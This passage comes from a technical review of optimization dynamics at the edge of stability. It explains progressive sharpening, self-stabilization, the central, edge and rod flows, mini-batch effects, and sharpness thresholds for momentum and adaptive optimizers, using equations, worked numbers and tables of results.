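Neural networks can fall into the first case as well. The tanh network that Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/600 fitted 99% of its images without its sharpness reaching 2/η = 600. With cross-entropy, the weights can travel infinitely far while the squared steps have a finite sum. In logistic regression on separable data, for example, the steps eventually shrink roughly like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so their sum diverges but the sum of their squares converges. Even a run that reaches the edge of stability belongs to the first case if it later settles at a minimum whose sharpness is just below 2/η.

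Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, studied training below the threshold across a wide range of learning rates. They trained a tanh network, a convolutional network and a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps, with batches of 4,096 images. They trained the tanh network with ten optimizers, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to about 1. At the lowest rates, the sharpness only fell from its initial value, and successive gradients pointed in almost the same direction. These runs are weak evidence about where training would end, because 200,000 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁷ cover only 0.02 units of time.

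In the more informative middle range, the sharpness grew while still below the threshold, and the curves for different optimizers nearly coincided once Lee and Lee adjusted the learning rate for each optimizer's overall scaling of the gradient. They conclude that the model determines the growth and the optimizer determines where the sharpness leaves the common curve. If the optimizer's step rule caused the growth, changing the rule should have changed the curve.

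Ahn and colleagues give a partial answer to when the steps fail to shrink to zero. They consider a region where the Hessian at every stationary point has either a negative eigenvalue or one above 2/η. Under mild technical conditions, they prove that gradient descent converges to none of these points, except from a set of starting weights with probability zero. The two-weight model at η = 0.3 is such a case, because all its minima have sharpness above 2/η.

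They also describe a case in which there are almost no points where training can settle. Networks with normalization layers usually contain weights whose overall scale does not affect the output. The gradient of the data loss is perpendicular to these weights, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, adds a gradient parallel to them. The two gradients cannot cancel, so the total gradient can be zero only if those weights are zero.

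In other networks, the steps persist because the path contains no minimum flat enough to stop at. Ahn and colleagues cite the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues measured as evidence that flat minima are often missing near the path. In ordinary training, the condition that Litman's theorem needs therefore depends on the growth in sharpness that the theorem was supposed to explain.

### Gradient flow has no threshold to reach

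Because gradient flow has no learning rate, no argument that relies on 2/η can explain why the sharpness also rises along it.

The identity does have a limit as η goes to zero, which shows what it measures. Both 2/η and the term subtracted from it go to infinity, but their difference stays finite. Write g for the gradient. Along gradient flow, ‖g‖² changes at the rate −2gᵀHg, and the loss falls at the rate ‖g‖². If each moment counts in proportion to ‖g‖², the average curvature along the path is therefore

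(‖g_start‖² − ‖g_end‖²) / (2 × total loss drop).

This average curvature along the path depends only on the gradient at the two ends and on the fall in the loss. In the two-weight model with y = 4, gradient flow from tiny equal weights starts near a saddle, where the gradient is almost zero, and ends at a minimum, where it is exactly zero. The average curvature is therefore almost zero, even though the sharpness doubles from start to end.

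## What stops the rise at 2/η

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness is above 2/η. On a neural network's loss, it oscillates instead, and the sharpness comes back down. Damian and colleagues attribute the difference to self-stabilization, a feedback that comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which are zero for a quadratic. As the weights swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, the third derivatives add a push toward flatter regions, and wider swings make the push stronger.

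### Two updates

Let u be the sharpest direction at a reference point where the sharpness S is exactly 2/η. Let x be the displacement of the weights from that point along u, and let y = S − 2/η.

The curvature along u is 2/η + y, so a gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y). This gives

x → −(1 + ηy)x.

The sign of x flips at every step. The swings widen while y is positive and narrow while y is negative.

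Two things change y. The ordinary gradient step raises the sharpness by ηα, where α = −∇L·∇S is the sharpening rate. The oscillation lowers it. At a distance x from the valley floor, the loss is higher than on the floor by ½Sx². This extra height depends on S, so the gradient gains a component ½x²∇S, which points toward higher sharpness. The component contains x² and not x, so it is the same on both sides of the valley and does not cancel from one step to the next. A step against it changes the sharpness by −½ηx²‖∇S‖². With β = ‖∇S‖²,

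y → y + η(α − ½βx²).

These simplified updates assume that α, β and u are constant, that ∇S is perpendicular to u, and that the loss has no curvature along ∇L and ∇S.

The two effects on the sharpness cancel when x² = 2α/β. If y is also zero, the size of the swings and the sharpness both stay constant.

Damian and colleagues assume that α is positive, but the updates don't explain why it would be. If α were negative, the sharpness would fall below 2/η and the swings would die out. Self-stabilization therefore explains why the sharpness stops at 2/η but not why it climbs there. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the learning rate mid-run, and their results support the assumption that α is positive at the threshold.

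### One cycle in numbers

With η = 0.01, α = 4 and β = 80,000, the threshold 2/η is 200, and the sharpness rises by 0.04 per step without oscillation. The oscillation balances this rise when |x| = 0.01.

Suppose the sharpness crosses 200 when |x| is only 0.001. To follow what happens next, Damian and colleagues ignore the sign flips and replace the steps with a smooth curve for |x| and y. Along this curve the quantity

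βx²/(2α) − log(βx²/(2α)) + y²/α

stays constant, so |x| and y return to their starting values after a full cycle. For the numbers above, the cycle looks like this:

| Step | Size of x | Sharpness | Extra loss from the swings, about x²/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.0001 |
| 110 | 0.01 | 203.8 | 0.01 |
| 145 | 0.025 | 200 | 0.065 |
| 180 | 0.01 | 196.2 | 0.01 |
| 290 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.0001 |

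During the first 110 steps, the swings are too small to stop the sharpness from rising, even though it is already above the threshold of 200. The sharpness peaks when |x| reaches 0.01, but the swings keep widening because it is still above 200. When it returns to 200, the swings are two and a half times their balanced size and the extra loss is at its maximum. The sharpness is then falling by 0.22 per step, more than five times as fast as it rose, so it drops well below the threshold. The swings then narrow until they are too small to hold the sharpness down, and it starts rising again. The fall from peak to trough takes 70 steps and the climb back takes 220, which produces the sawtooth shape seen in real runs.

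A smaller displacement at the crossing leads to a larger cycle. If |x| is 0.0001 when the sharpness reaches 200, the sharpness peaks at 205.7 and the swings reach 0.034.

The averages of x² and y are the same for cycles of any size. Over a full cycle, y returns to its starting value, so α − ½βx² averages zero and x² averages 2α/β. The size of x also returns to its starting value, so y averages zero and the average sharpness is exactly 2/η.

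### Gradient descent under a constraint

On average, the oscillation cancels the part of each step that would raise the sharpness and leaves the rest unchanged. Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the threshold behaves as if it were minimizing the loss under the constraint S ≤ 2/η.

They compare the path of the actual weights with a constrained path. Each step on the constrained path is an ordinary gradient descent step followed by a move to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along u. Their theorem describes the actual weights as the constrained path plus an oscillation that follows a more general version of the updates for x and y. The actual loss equals the loss on the constrained path plus x²/η, up to a smaller error. Because the loss on the constrained path falls steadily, the actual loss falls over long stretches despite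 its spikes.

The theorem requires the following:

- The sharpening rate α is positive all along the constrained path, and the gradients of the loss and the sharpness are far from perpendicular.
- All other Hessian eigenvalues lie clearly below 2/η.
- The fourth derivatives of the loss are small enough, compared with the third, for a third-order expansion to be accurate.
- In directions other than u, the second and third derivatives have only a small effect, and the loss has little negative curvature.
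- The predicted swings never become much smaller than their balanced size.

The guarantee holds for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). In the example, 1/(η√α) is 50 steps and the cycle takes about 300, so the theorem covers a period comparable to a cycle, not the rest of training. Damian and colleagues note that the theorem does not prove convergence to a solution of the constrained problem.

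Damian and colleagues' experiments cover much longer stretches of training. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer Transformer on SST2, a set of sentences labeled by sentiment, all with the squared loss. Gradient descent stayed close to the constrained path throughout training, while its distance from gradient flow grew steadily. After a few cycles the swings settled at their predicted balanced size. In some other runs, especially with the logistic loss, the fourth derivatives were too large for the theorem, and the researchers needed a generalized version of their predictions to track the runs.

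The constraint restricts movement in only two directions, u and ∇S. Gradient descent can take full advantage of a large learning rate in all other directions, which helps explain why training at the threshold is fast.

If the sharpness starts far above 2/η, the weights may diverge before the feedback moves them to a flatter region. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is why learning rate warm-up works. Raising η in small increments keeps the sharpness only slightly above the threshold, and the weights move to a slightly flatter region before the next increment.

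### Averaging out the oscillation

With more than one unstable direction, the exact oscillation becomes very hard to analyze. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen and colleagues describe only the average position of the weights and the average squared size of the swings, σ². Averaging the gradient over the swings removes the term proportional to x, because x averages zero, but keeps the term proportional to x². The average position w therefore follows

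dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, and Cohen and colleagues call it the central flow. Here η is included in the speed, so one unit of time matches one step. Along this flow the chain rule gives

dS/dt = η(α − ½βσ²).

To find σ², Cohen and colleagues require that the sharpness never exceed 2/η. Below this threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. At the threshold, if α is positive, σ² must equal 2α/β to keep the sharpness constant. If α is negative, σ² is zero and the sharpness falls below the threshold.

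Cohen and colleagues derive the central flow by assuming the ceiling at 2/η, which they take from observation, whereas self-stabilization explains why the ceiling exists. Their derivation uses nothing specific to neural networks, and they suspect that the central flow also holds for other losses on which the sharpness rises to 2/η.

Inserting σ² = 2α/β into the flow removes the component of the loss gradient along ∇S. The loss then changes at the rate

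dL/dt = −η(‖∇L‖² − α²/β),

which is never positive. Compared with gradient flow, the central flow loses a fraction of its speed equal to the squared cosine of the angle between ∇L and ∇S. If the angle is 60 degrees, it is a quarter slower. A larger η still speeds up movement along the path, but it now also changes the path by lowering the ceiling on the sharpness.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on several architectures, including a Vision Transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The predicted σ² matched the measured size of the swings, averaged over time. The central flow also predicted the smoothed training loss, which is the loss at w plus σ²/η. In the example above, σ²/η is 0.01.

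The approximation gets worse as the learning rate increases. Higher-order terms in the loss can also make σ² slightly wrong, so errors build up, and large spikes can make the flow inaccurate. Cohen and colleagues saw the last two problems more often with cross-entropy than with squared loss.

Their derivation is informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) studies gradient descent on a loss g + εh, where g is a steep-sided valley with a flat floor, h adds a gentle slope, and ε is small. The weights change on three timescales. They switch sides of the valley at every step, go through a cycle of self-stabilization in roughly 1/√ε steps, and drift along the valley in roughly 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks to zero, the drift approaches the central flow. Berthier calls this derivation formal because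 it matches terms of the same size without bounding the remainder.

In Berthier's examples, h slopes down toward the sharper part of the valley, so the sharpening comes from the choice of h. The framework explains what happens at the threshold but not why the losses of real networks slope this way.

The examples also show how the central flow can fail. While the sharpness is below 2/η, the swings shrink exponentially. If h has no slope across the valley to keep the weights slightly off center, x becomes so small that the sharpness rises far beyond 2/η before the swings grow large enough to reduce it. In Berthier's test, the push toward lower sharpness was then so strong that training diverged. Berthier conjectures that the central flow requires some disturbance across the valley, such as a gradient, noise or rounding errors.

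The cycles also tend to die out in real networks with one unstable direction, which the simple updates for x and y cannot explain. Computed in whole steps, these updates make the cycle in the example about a tenth wider each time. Berthier studies a toy model with g = ½(y + ζx)x², where y is the sharpness on the valley floor and ζ measures how lopsided the valley is across its width. Berthier finds that the cycles in this model shrink if ζ² is greater than 2/9 and grow if it is smaller. It is an open problem why networks have the structure that damps the cycles.

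### Flows that keep the oscillation

The central flow holds the sharpness exactly at 2/η, so it cannot reproduce the first overshoot or the cycles that follow. Two other models let the size of the oscillation change over time.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, represents the weights as jumping between the two ends of a segment. The center of the segment moves down the average of the gradients at its two ends. Its direction turns toward the sharpest direction of the Hessian, and its half-length x obeys

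dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

where one gradient descent step takes η units of time. Nothing in these equations forces the sharpness to stay at 2/η. A longer segment changes the average gradient in a way that steers the center toward flatter regions, so the ceiling comes out of the equations.

Marion tested edge flow on a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, each with the squared loss and with cross-entropy, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. Edge flow followed gradient descent through the first overshoot and the damped oscillation after it. Marion also ran the central flow on the convolutional network with the squared loss. The two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, so resolving the cycles made little difference to the path.

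In Marion's simulations of a small fully connected network, two changes reduced the loss spike at the first crossing. The first was computing the motion of the center in finer steps. With four substeps per gradient descent step, edge flow stayed stable at η = 0.4, where gradient descent diverged. The second was setting a higher minimum for x. The swings then started larger, which brought the sharpness down sooner and reduced the overshoot, as the numerical example of the cycle would suggest. Later behavior was the same for every minimum tried.

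Rod flow, introduced by Regis and Chewi in February 2026, also follows the midpoint of successive weight settings and the segment between them. Marion found that the original version failed at the first crossing, with sharpness drifting past 2/η just as under gradient flow. He traced the problem to the equation for the segment's length, which contained the full gradient, including the slow drift along the valley, so crossing the threshold did not make the length grow exponentially.

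In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi correct this by deriving rod flow from the edge coupling, Litman's function of two successive weight settings. Write w for their midpoint and δ for half their difference. Up to a factor of two, the edge coupling is then

Ψ(w, δ) = ½[L(w + δ) + L(w − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η.

The new rod flow moves w downhill on Ψ and δ uphill. For small δ this gives

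dδ/dt = (ηH − 2)δ,

so the part of δ along an eigenvector of the Hessian H grows if the eigenvalue is above 2/η and shrinks if it is below. Here one unit of time is one step again.

The central flow comes from the same function, Ψ, which for small δ is approximately L(w) + ½δᵀ(H − 2/η)δ. If the sharpness is below 2/η, the δ that maximizes this expression is zero. If it is above 2/η, there is no maximum. If it equals 2/η, every δ along u gives the same value, so maximizing leaves the size of the oscillation undetermined. Regis and Chewi then require the sharpness to stay at or below 2/η from that moment on. This constraint determines the average of δδᵀ and reproduces the central flow.

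The three models compare as follows:

| Flow | Size of the oscillation | Sharpness after the first crossing | Main work per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Computed from the constraint S ≤ 2/η | Exactly 2/η | Top eigenvectors of the Hessian and an optimization problem |
| Edge flow | Follows its own equation | Overshoots, then oscillates around 2/η | Two gradients and one Hessian–vector product |
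| Rod flow, new version | Follows its own equation | Overshoots, then oscillates around 2/η | Two gradients |

Regis and Chewi ran all three, along with another recent flow, on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. They trained each network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss and started the flows 500 or 1,000 steps before the first crossing. All four flows settled at the threshold and stayed more than ten times closer to the center of the oscillating weights than gradient flow did. Rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best on the fully connected and convolutional networks. On the Vision Transformer, the four flows' distances were within a factor of two of one another, and the central flow was slightly the closest.

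To time the first crossing correctly, Regis and Chewi had to set a minimum size for δ in rod flow. Without it, δ shrinks toward zero below the threshold and would take very long to grow back. In actual training, rounding errors keep the swings from vanishing. With the usual 32-bit numbers, they keep the component of the step along the sharpest direction at around 10⁻⁸. The height of the first overshoot therefore depends partly on the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

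### Several directions at the threshold

In most runs, more Hessian eigenvalues reach 2/η as training continues. In the Vision Transformer that Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached 2/η at about step 2,900 and the second largest at about step 3,600. The weights then oscillate along both eigenvectors at once. Damian and colleagues leave this case open. Their argument uses the gradient of the sharpness, which does not exist where the two largest eigenvalues are equal, so it does not carry over directly.

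The cycles also change when a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold. In a fully connected network that Berthier trained with the squared loss, the fluctuations in curvature shrank while only one eigenvalue was at the threshold. They grew and then persisted once the second arrived.

When two eigenvalues are at the threshold, the oscillation has to control three quantities with only two swing sizes. Let a₁ and a₂ be the sizes of the swings along the two directions, with signs that show whether they are in step. To keep both eigenvalues from rising, the swings have to hold back the curvature along each direction and the mixed second derivative between the two. Their effects on these quantities depend on a₁², a₂² and a₁a₂. Suppose balance requires a₁² = 1, a₂² = 1 and a₁a₂ = 0. No fixed pair of swings meets all three conditions, because the first two make a₁a₂ either 1 or −1. A changing pair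 can meet them on average, for example by being in step half the time and out of step the other half. Berthier shows that there is generally no steady state in such cases, so the oscillation has to keep changing.

The central flow needs only the averages, which Cohen and colleagues collect in a matrix Σ, the covariance of the swings. They determine Σ from the conditions that no eigenvalue at 2/η may rise, that the swings occur only in directions with curvature 2/η, and that no direction has negative variance. Later in the same Vision Transformer run, when three eigenvalues were at the threshold, the flow correctly predicted the time-averaged size of the swings in all three directions, although the swings looked erratic.

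Rod flow has a single vector δ at any moment, so δδᵀ can match Σ only on average, as δ turns. Regis and Chewi tested this on a fully connected network with two eigenvalues at the threshold. They averaged δδᵀ over windows of different lengths and measured how far the average was from the central flow's Σ, where zero means they are identical. The distance was 0.69 for a single step and 0.06 for a window of 250 steps, so the central flow is close to a time average of rod flow.

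The weights become harder to track as each additional eigenvalue reaches the threshold. In a longer run of the same network, the flows' errors grew about tenfold when the second eigenvalue reached the threshold and about twofold when the third did. Rod flow and the central flow were still more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow was.

### Why the sharpness can sit above 2/η

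With one unstable direction, the updates for x and y give an average sharpness of exactly 2/η. Marion reports that once several eigenvalues reach 2/η, the sharpness under gradient descent settles somewhat above it, and that the same happens under edge flow by a smaller amount. Marion does not explain the excess but expects it to have little effect on the loss.

The rod flow equation for δ suggests why the sharpness can stay above 2/η. Under this equation, the length of δ grows when the curvature along δ is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. If the swings neither die out nor grow without limit, the curvature along δ must therefore average 2/η. The sharpness equals this curvature only while δ points in the sharpest direction. When several eigenvalues are near the threshold, δ keeps turning and spends time in flatter directions, so the sharpness must be above 2/η to keep the average at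 2/η. For example, suppose that two eigenvalues differ by 4 and that, on average, a quarter of the squared length of δ lies along the flatter eigenvector. If 2/η is 200, the eigenvalues are 201 and 197.

When the weights swing widely, the average curvature along the segment between the ends of the swing has to match 2/η, so the measured sharpness depends on where along the segment one measures it. Suppose there is one unstable direction and the curvature at distance s from the midpoint is c − bs². Its average over a segment of half-length x is c − bx²/3. If b is positive, the curvature at the midpoint is therefore bx²/3 above 2/η, and at the two ends, where the weights are, it is 2bx²/3 below. If b is negative, the ends are above 2/η and the midpoint is below.

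In their work on the central flow, Cohen and colleagues report eigenvalues at midpoints, which makes their plots slightly crisper. Damian and colleagues plot two-step averages because the sharpness can differ between the two sides of the valley, which makes it jump up or down at every step.

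## Mini-batches, other optimizers and language models

People rarely train large networks by full-batch gradient descent. They usually compute each step from a small batch of examples, and may add momentum or use an optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. All of these choices change the level at which the sharpness stops rising, and some also change how it rises.

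### Small batches slow the rise

SGD computes each step from a random batch of B of the N training examples. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that the sharpness rises less with smaller batches. Yoo and colleagues add that, when batches are small, a larger learning rate reduces the rise further.

Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, call the slowdown conservative sharpening. They return to the random quadratic model and train it with SGD. Let λ be one eigenvalue of the NTK, let σ = √λ, and let T be the sum of all the NTK eigenvalues divided by N. Write p for the number of weights, e for the variance of the initial errors and s for the variance of the second derivatives that belong to λ's eigenvector. On average, the first step raises λ by about

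η² p e s T / B.

Noise speeds up the growth at first, because each step changes the output gradients in a partly random direction, and adding a random change to a vector makes it longer on average.

The slowdown appears at the second step. With full batches, σ tends to curve upward. With small batches it curves upward less, and the shortfall is about

η³ p e s σ³ / (B N²).

The second step continues the growth from the first only if the error along the eigenvector remains. Any step along that eigenvector removes part of the error, which reduces the growth by an amount proportional to the square of the step's component in that direction. When the errors are random and independent, this square is on average N/B times as large with SGD as with full batches.

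Because of the factor σ³, noise holds back the largest eigenvalues most. In simulations averaged over 100 random starts, small batches made the top eigenvalue rise faster at first and level off sooner. The formulas cover only the first two steps and assume that the errors are unrelated to the gradients at the start, which is not true of a network partway through training.

Yoo and colleagues reach the slowdown through the layer imbalance, C = ‖u‖² − v² in their two-layer network with one hidden unit. Gradient flow conserves C, but finite steps do not. Let g be the average, over the batch, of each example's error times its input. The loss then has the gradient vg with respect to u and u·g with respect to v. In one step, the changes proportional to η cancel, and C grows by

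η²(v²‖g‖² − (u·g)²).

With random batches, g is the full-batch average plus noise ζ, which on average adds v²‖ζ‖² − (u·ζ)² to the bracket. If the layers are balanced, (u·ζ)² cannot exceed v²‖ζ‖², so noise can only increase C. In this model, a larger C means a flatter minimum as long as C is below the value C̃ that the data determine.

In Yoo and colleagues' theorem, the extra growth is proportional to η²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)). For N = 1,000 examples, cutting the batch size B from 100 to 10 makes it eleven times as large. A unit of training time contains 1/η steps, so over a fixed time the effect is roughly proportional to η/B. This fits the observation that small batches and large learning rates both weaken sharpening. On the cat and dog pictures, C always stayed in the range where noise raises it. Yoo and colleagues point out that their theorem compares single steps from the same weights, so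 it does not prove that SGD ends at a flatter minimum.

### Small batches also lower the ceiling

Suppose the output gradients of the N examples are orthogonal, each with squared length a, and the model is linear in its weights. The full-batch sharpness is then a/N, while the sharpness of the loss on any single example is a. Each step of SGD with one example per batch multiplies that example's error by 1 − ηa and leaves the other errors unchanged, so SGD is stable only if a is below 2/η. The full-batch sharpness must therefore stay below 2/(ηN), which is 1/N of the threshold for full-batch gradient descent.

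Agarwala and Pennington derive a general version of this limit for the squared loss. When all the eigenvalues are far below 2/η, their measure of noise is approximately

𝒦 ≈ ηT/(2B),

and training becomes unstable when 𝒦 reaches 1. In the example T equals a, so the formula gives the same limit. Eigenvalues close to 2/η count for more than this approximation suggests. In their experiments with small batches, 𝒦 settled near 1, much as the sharpness settles near 2/η with full batches. The limit applies to a sum over many eigenvalues, so it does not fix the value of the largest one.

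Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed another quantity, batch sharpness, which levels off at 2/η under SGD. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. In the example, it equals a.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the gap between the full-batch sharpness and 2/η by adding noise to the self-stabilization updates. As before, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, y is S − 2/η, α is the sharpening rate and β is ‖∇S‖². Let ξ be the noise in the gradient along the sharpest direction, with variance ν². Then

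x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηξ

y → y + η(α − ½βx²).

For the sharpness to hold steady, x² must still average 2α/β. But noise now adds η²ν² to the average of x² at every step. The swings have to shrink by as much between one burst of noise and the next, which requires a negative y. The sharpness settles at about

2/η − ηβν²/(4α).

With the values from the earlier cycle, η = 0.01, α = 4 and β = 80,000, the threshold is 200. When the noise has ν = 0.2, the sharpness is about 198. Cutting the batch size to a quarter quadruples the noise variance and lowers the sharpness to about 192.

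Liao and colleagues prove that SGD stays close to a more general version of these updates, but only for small noise and for a number of steps of order 1/(η√α). They report that the predicted gaps agree with measured ones in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10.

Their formula gives the sharpness at which the rise ends. It assumes that α is positive, and their expected sharpening rate before the threshold is the same as for gradient descent. However, the updates imply some slowing just below the threshold, because noise keeps x from decaying to zero there. In the example, the noise cancels about a fifth of α at a sharpness of 190, but only about a twentieth at 150. At this noise level, the mechanism cannot explain a slower rise far below the threshold.

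### Can noise cause sharpening?

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, give noise the opposite role and attribute progressive sharpening to it. Their main subject is the idea that different networks come to represent data in similar ways. They use a known approximation, in which SGD with finite steps minimizes

L + η × (the squared length of a single example's loss gradient, averaged over the examples).

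They call the averaged quantity the entropy and its push on the weights an entropic force, by analogy with physics. Many weights can fit the data equally well. Among these, L has no slope, so only the entropic force remains, and it moves the weights to where the entropy is lowest.

Ziyin and Chuang work out that point for deep linear networks. Linearly transforming the inputs changes the sharpness there but not the representation. If the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, the point can be arbitrarily sharp, and the drift toward it increases the sharpness. They add in a footnote that for other data the same force reduces the sharpness.

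The network with one hidden unit, v(u·x), can do either. If the labels contain random noise unrelated to the inputs, the entropy at the best fit is proportional to the variance of u·x plus v² times the total variance of the inputs. The next table compares balanced weights (v² = 1) with the weights that minimize this entropy. In both datasets the label is one of the inputs plus noise.

| Inputs | Sharpness, balanced weights | v² at lowest entropy | Sharpness at lowest entropy |
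|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with variances 100 and 0.01; the label follows the second | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100, each with variance 1; the label follows the first | 2 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

The entropic force lowers v and raises C in both cases, as noise does in the analysis by Yoo and colleagues. The outcomes differ because the two cases have different values of C̃, the imbalance at which the minimum is flattest. For the two inputs, C̃ is about 100, and the force raises C to about that value. For the 100 inputs, C̃ is zero, so any increase in C makes the minimum sharper. For the 1,000 cat and dog pictures, C stayed far below C̃, so in this model noise should flatten the loss.

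The larger difficulty is that networks such as the VGG sharpen strongly under gradient flow. The entropic term has a factor of η, and Ziyin and Chuang themselves state that it is exactly zero in that case. Halving η would also halve how far the entropic force moves the weights in a given training time, but the full-batch runs of Cohen and colleagues followed the same curve of sharpness against time at every learning rate.

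The entropic force therefore cannot be the main cause of the rise in those experiments. It could matter over much longer times, after the loss has almost stopped falling. Ziyin and Chuang's argument applies in that limit, where training time goes to infinity before the learning rate goes to zero.

### Thresholds for other optimizers

Heavy-ball momentum keeps a running sum of gradients, m → βm + ∇L, and steps by −ηm. Here β is the fraction of the old sum kept at each step, not ‖∇S‖². Each move is therefore β times the previous move plus an ordinary gradient step.

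To find the threshold, take a quadratic with curvature a and its minimum at zero, and suppose the weight alternates forever between 1 and −1. On the way from 1 to −1, the gradient contributes −ηa. The previous move was +2, so momentum contributes 2β. Hence −1 = 1 − ηa + 2β, and the threshold is

(2 + 2β)/η.

Nesterov's version first makes the momentum move and then computes the gradient at the point it has reached, which is 1 + 2β. The gradient step multiplies this by 1 − ηa, so −1 = (1 + 2β)(1 − ηa), and the threshold is

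(2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)).

With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the thresholds are 380 for heavy ball and 136 for Nesterov, compared with 200 for gradient descent.

Adaptive optimizers such as RMSprop and Adam divide each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If P is the diagonal matrix of these estimates, the step is −ηP⁻¹∇L. In the rescaled weights P^(1/2)θ, this is ordinary gradient descent with the Hessian P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). The top eigenvalue of that matrix, called the preconditioned sharpness, replaces S in the comparison with 2/η. Adam also averages its gradients with a momentum coefficient β, which multiplies the threshold by (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 for the common value β = 0.9.

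Preconditioned sharpness can rise because the Hessian grows or because the gradients, and therefore P, shrink. The second cause can occur on a quadratic loss, where the ordinary sharpness never changes.

Islamov and colleagues extend the definition to the many optimizers that choose the step d that minimizes ∇L·d + ‖d‖²/(2η), where ‖d‖ is some measure of length. Ordinary length gives gradient descent. For any such measure, they define the generalized sharpness as the largest value of dᵀHd/‖d‖² over all directions d. This is S for ordinary length and the preconditioned sharpness for length measured through P.

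They tested new cases with full-batch training of fully connected networks, convolutional networks and Transformers:

- **ℓ∞-descent** measures a step by its largest entry, so every weight moves by the same amount.
- **Block coordinate descent** updates only the layer with the largest gradient.
- **Spectral gradient descent**, which underlies the optimizer Muon, measures each layer's step by how much it can stretch a vector.

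In all three, the generalized sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near or slightly above it. With ℓ∞-descent and spectral gradient descent on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η. The two measures have very different scales. For example, if H is the identity matrix for p weights, the ordinary sharpness is 1 and the generalized sharpness for ℓ∞-descent is p.

Most of these values are estimates. Computing the exact maximum for ℓ∞-descent is intractable in general, so Islamov and colleagues ran an approximate search from several random starting points and kept the largest result. With too few starting points, the estimate was too low.

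The theory behind the threshold is also weaker here. They prove that these methods converge on a quadratic with positive curvature in every direction when the generalized sharpness is below 2/η. Above 2/η they prove divergence only from particular starting points, whereas ordinary gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point. An experiment suggests that divergence is more general. They repeated Cohen and colleagues' switch to a quadratic approximation during spectral gradient descent on a convolutional network, and training on the approximation again diverged only at the edge of stability.

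### Ten optimizers, one curve

Lee and Lee found that different optimizers sharpened a network along nearly the same curve, but they tested only methods that combine past gradients with fixed coefficients. The ten optimizers were plain SGD, two settings each of heavy ball, Nesterov and a mixture of momentum with plain steps, and three that average the gradients twice in succession. All runs of a given network started from the same weights.

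With heavy-ball momentum at β = 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as far as it would without momentum. Lee and Lee therefore compare runs by a rescaled learning rate h, which is η times this sum. As h rises, the sharpness at the end of training first falls, then rises, and finally falls as k/h, where the constant k depends only on the optimizer. The ten optimizers differ clearly only in this last range.

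| Optimizer | k | h where the last range begins | k/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 2 | 0.003 | 667 |
| Heavy ball, β = 0.5 | 6 | 0.01 | 600 |
| Heavy ball, β = 0.9 | 38 | 0.05 | 760 |
| Nesterov, β = 0.9 | 13.6 | 0.02 | 679 |
| Double averaging, 36-step oscillation | 0.38 | 0.0007 | 541 |
| Double averaging, 6-step oscillation | 3 | 0.005 | 600 |

The values of k for heavy ball and Nesterov match the formulas above. Double averaging can lower the limit far below that of plain SGD, because the weights become unstable through a slow oscillation instead of flipping sides at every step. Across the ten optimizers, h at the start of the last range varies about seventyfold, but k/h ranges only from 541 to 905. The fully connected tanh network seems to sharpen to roughly that level before any of the optimizers limits it.

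Lee and Lee call the first two ranges a low-rate softening regime and a middle-rate sharpening regime. But every run lasted 200,000 steps, so a run at rate h covered 200,000h units of training time. The boundary between the two regimes is at h = 0.00005 for all ten optimizers, which corresponds to 10 units of time. If small steps of any kind follow gradient flow, then plotting the final sharpness against h is the same as plotting the sharpness of gradient flow against time, which falls until about time 10 and then rises.

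Their data support this reading. When they plotted sharpness against time, the curves for the low-rate runs overlapped almost perfectly, and sharpness in individual runs at higher rates dipped before it rose. A run at h = 0.00001 covers 2 units of time and would presumably begin to sharpen if it lasted for more than a million steps. The first two regimes therefore mostly reflect where each run stopped on a common path, and only the last reflects a real effect of the learning rate.

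The shared curve is evidence only about methods that approach the same gradient flow as their steps shrink. Lee and Lee left out adaptive optimizers, whose scaling by P changes the path even for tiny steps and could also change the amount of sharpening. The convolutional network and the Vision Transformer each had their own curve, with the same dip and rise.

### Language models

Some fast software for training language models does not support the Hessian–vector products needed to compute the sharpness. Two studies from 2026 measure substitutes for it.

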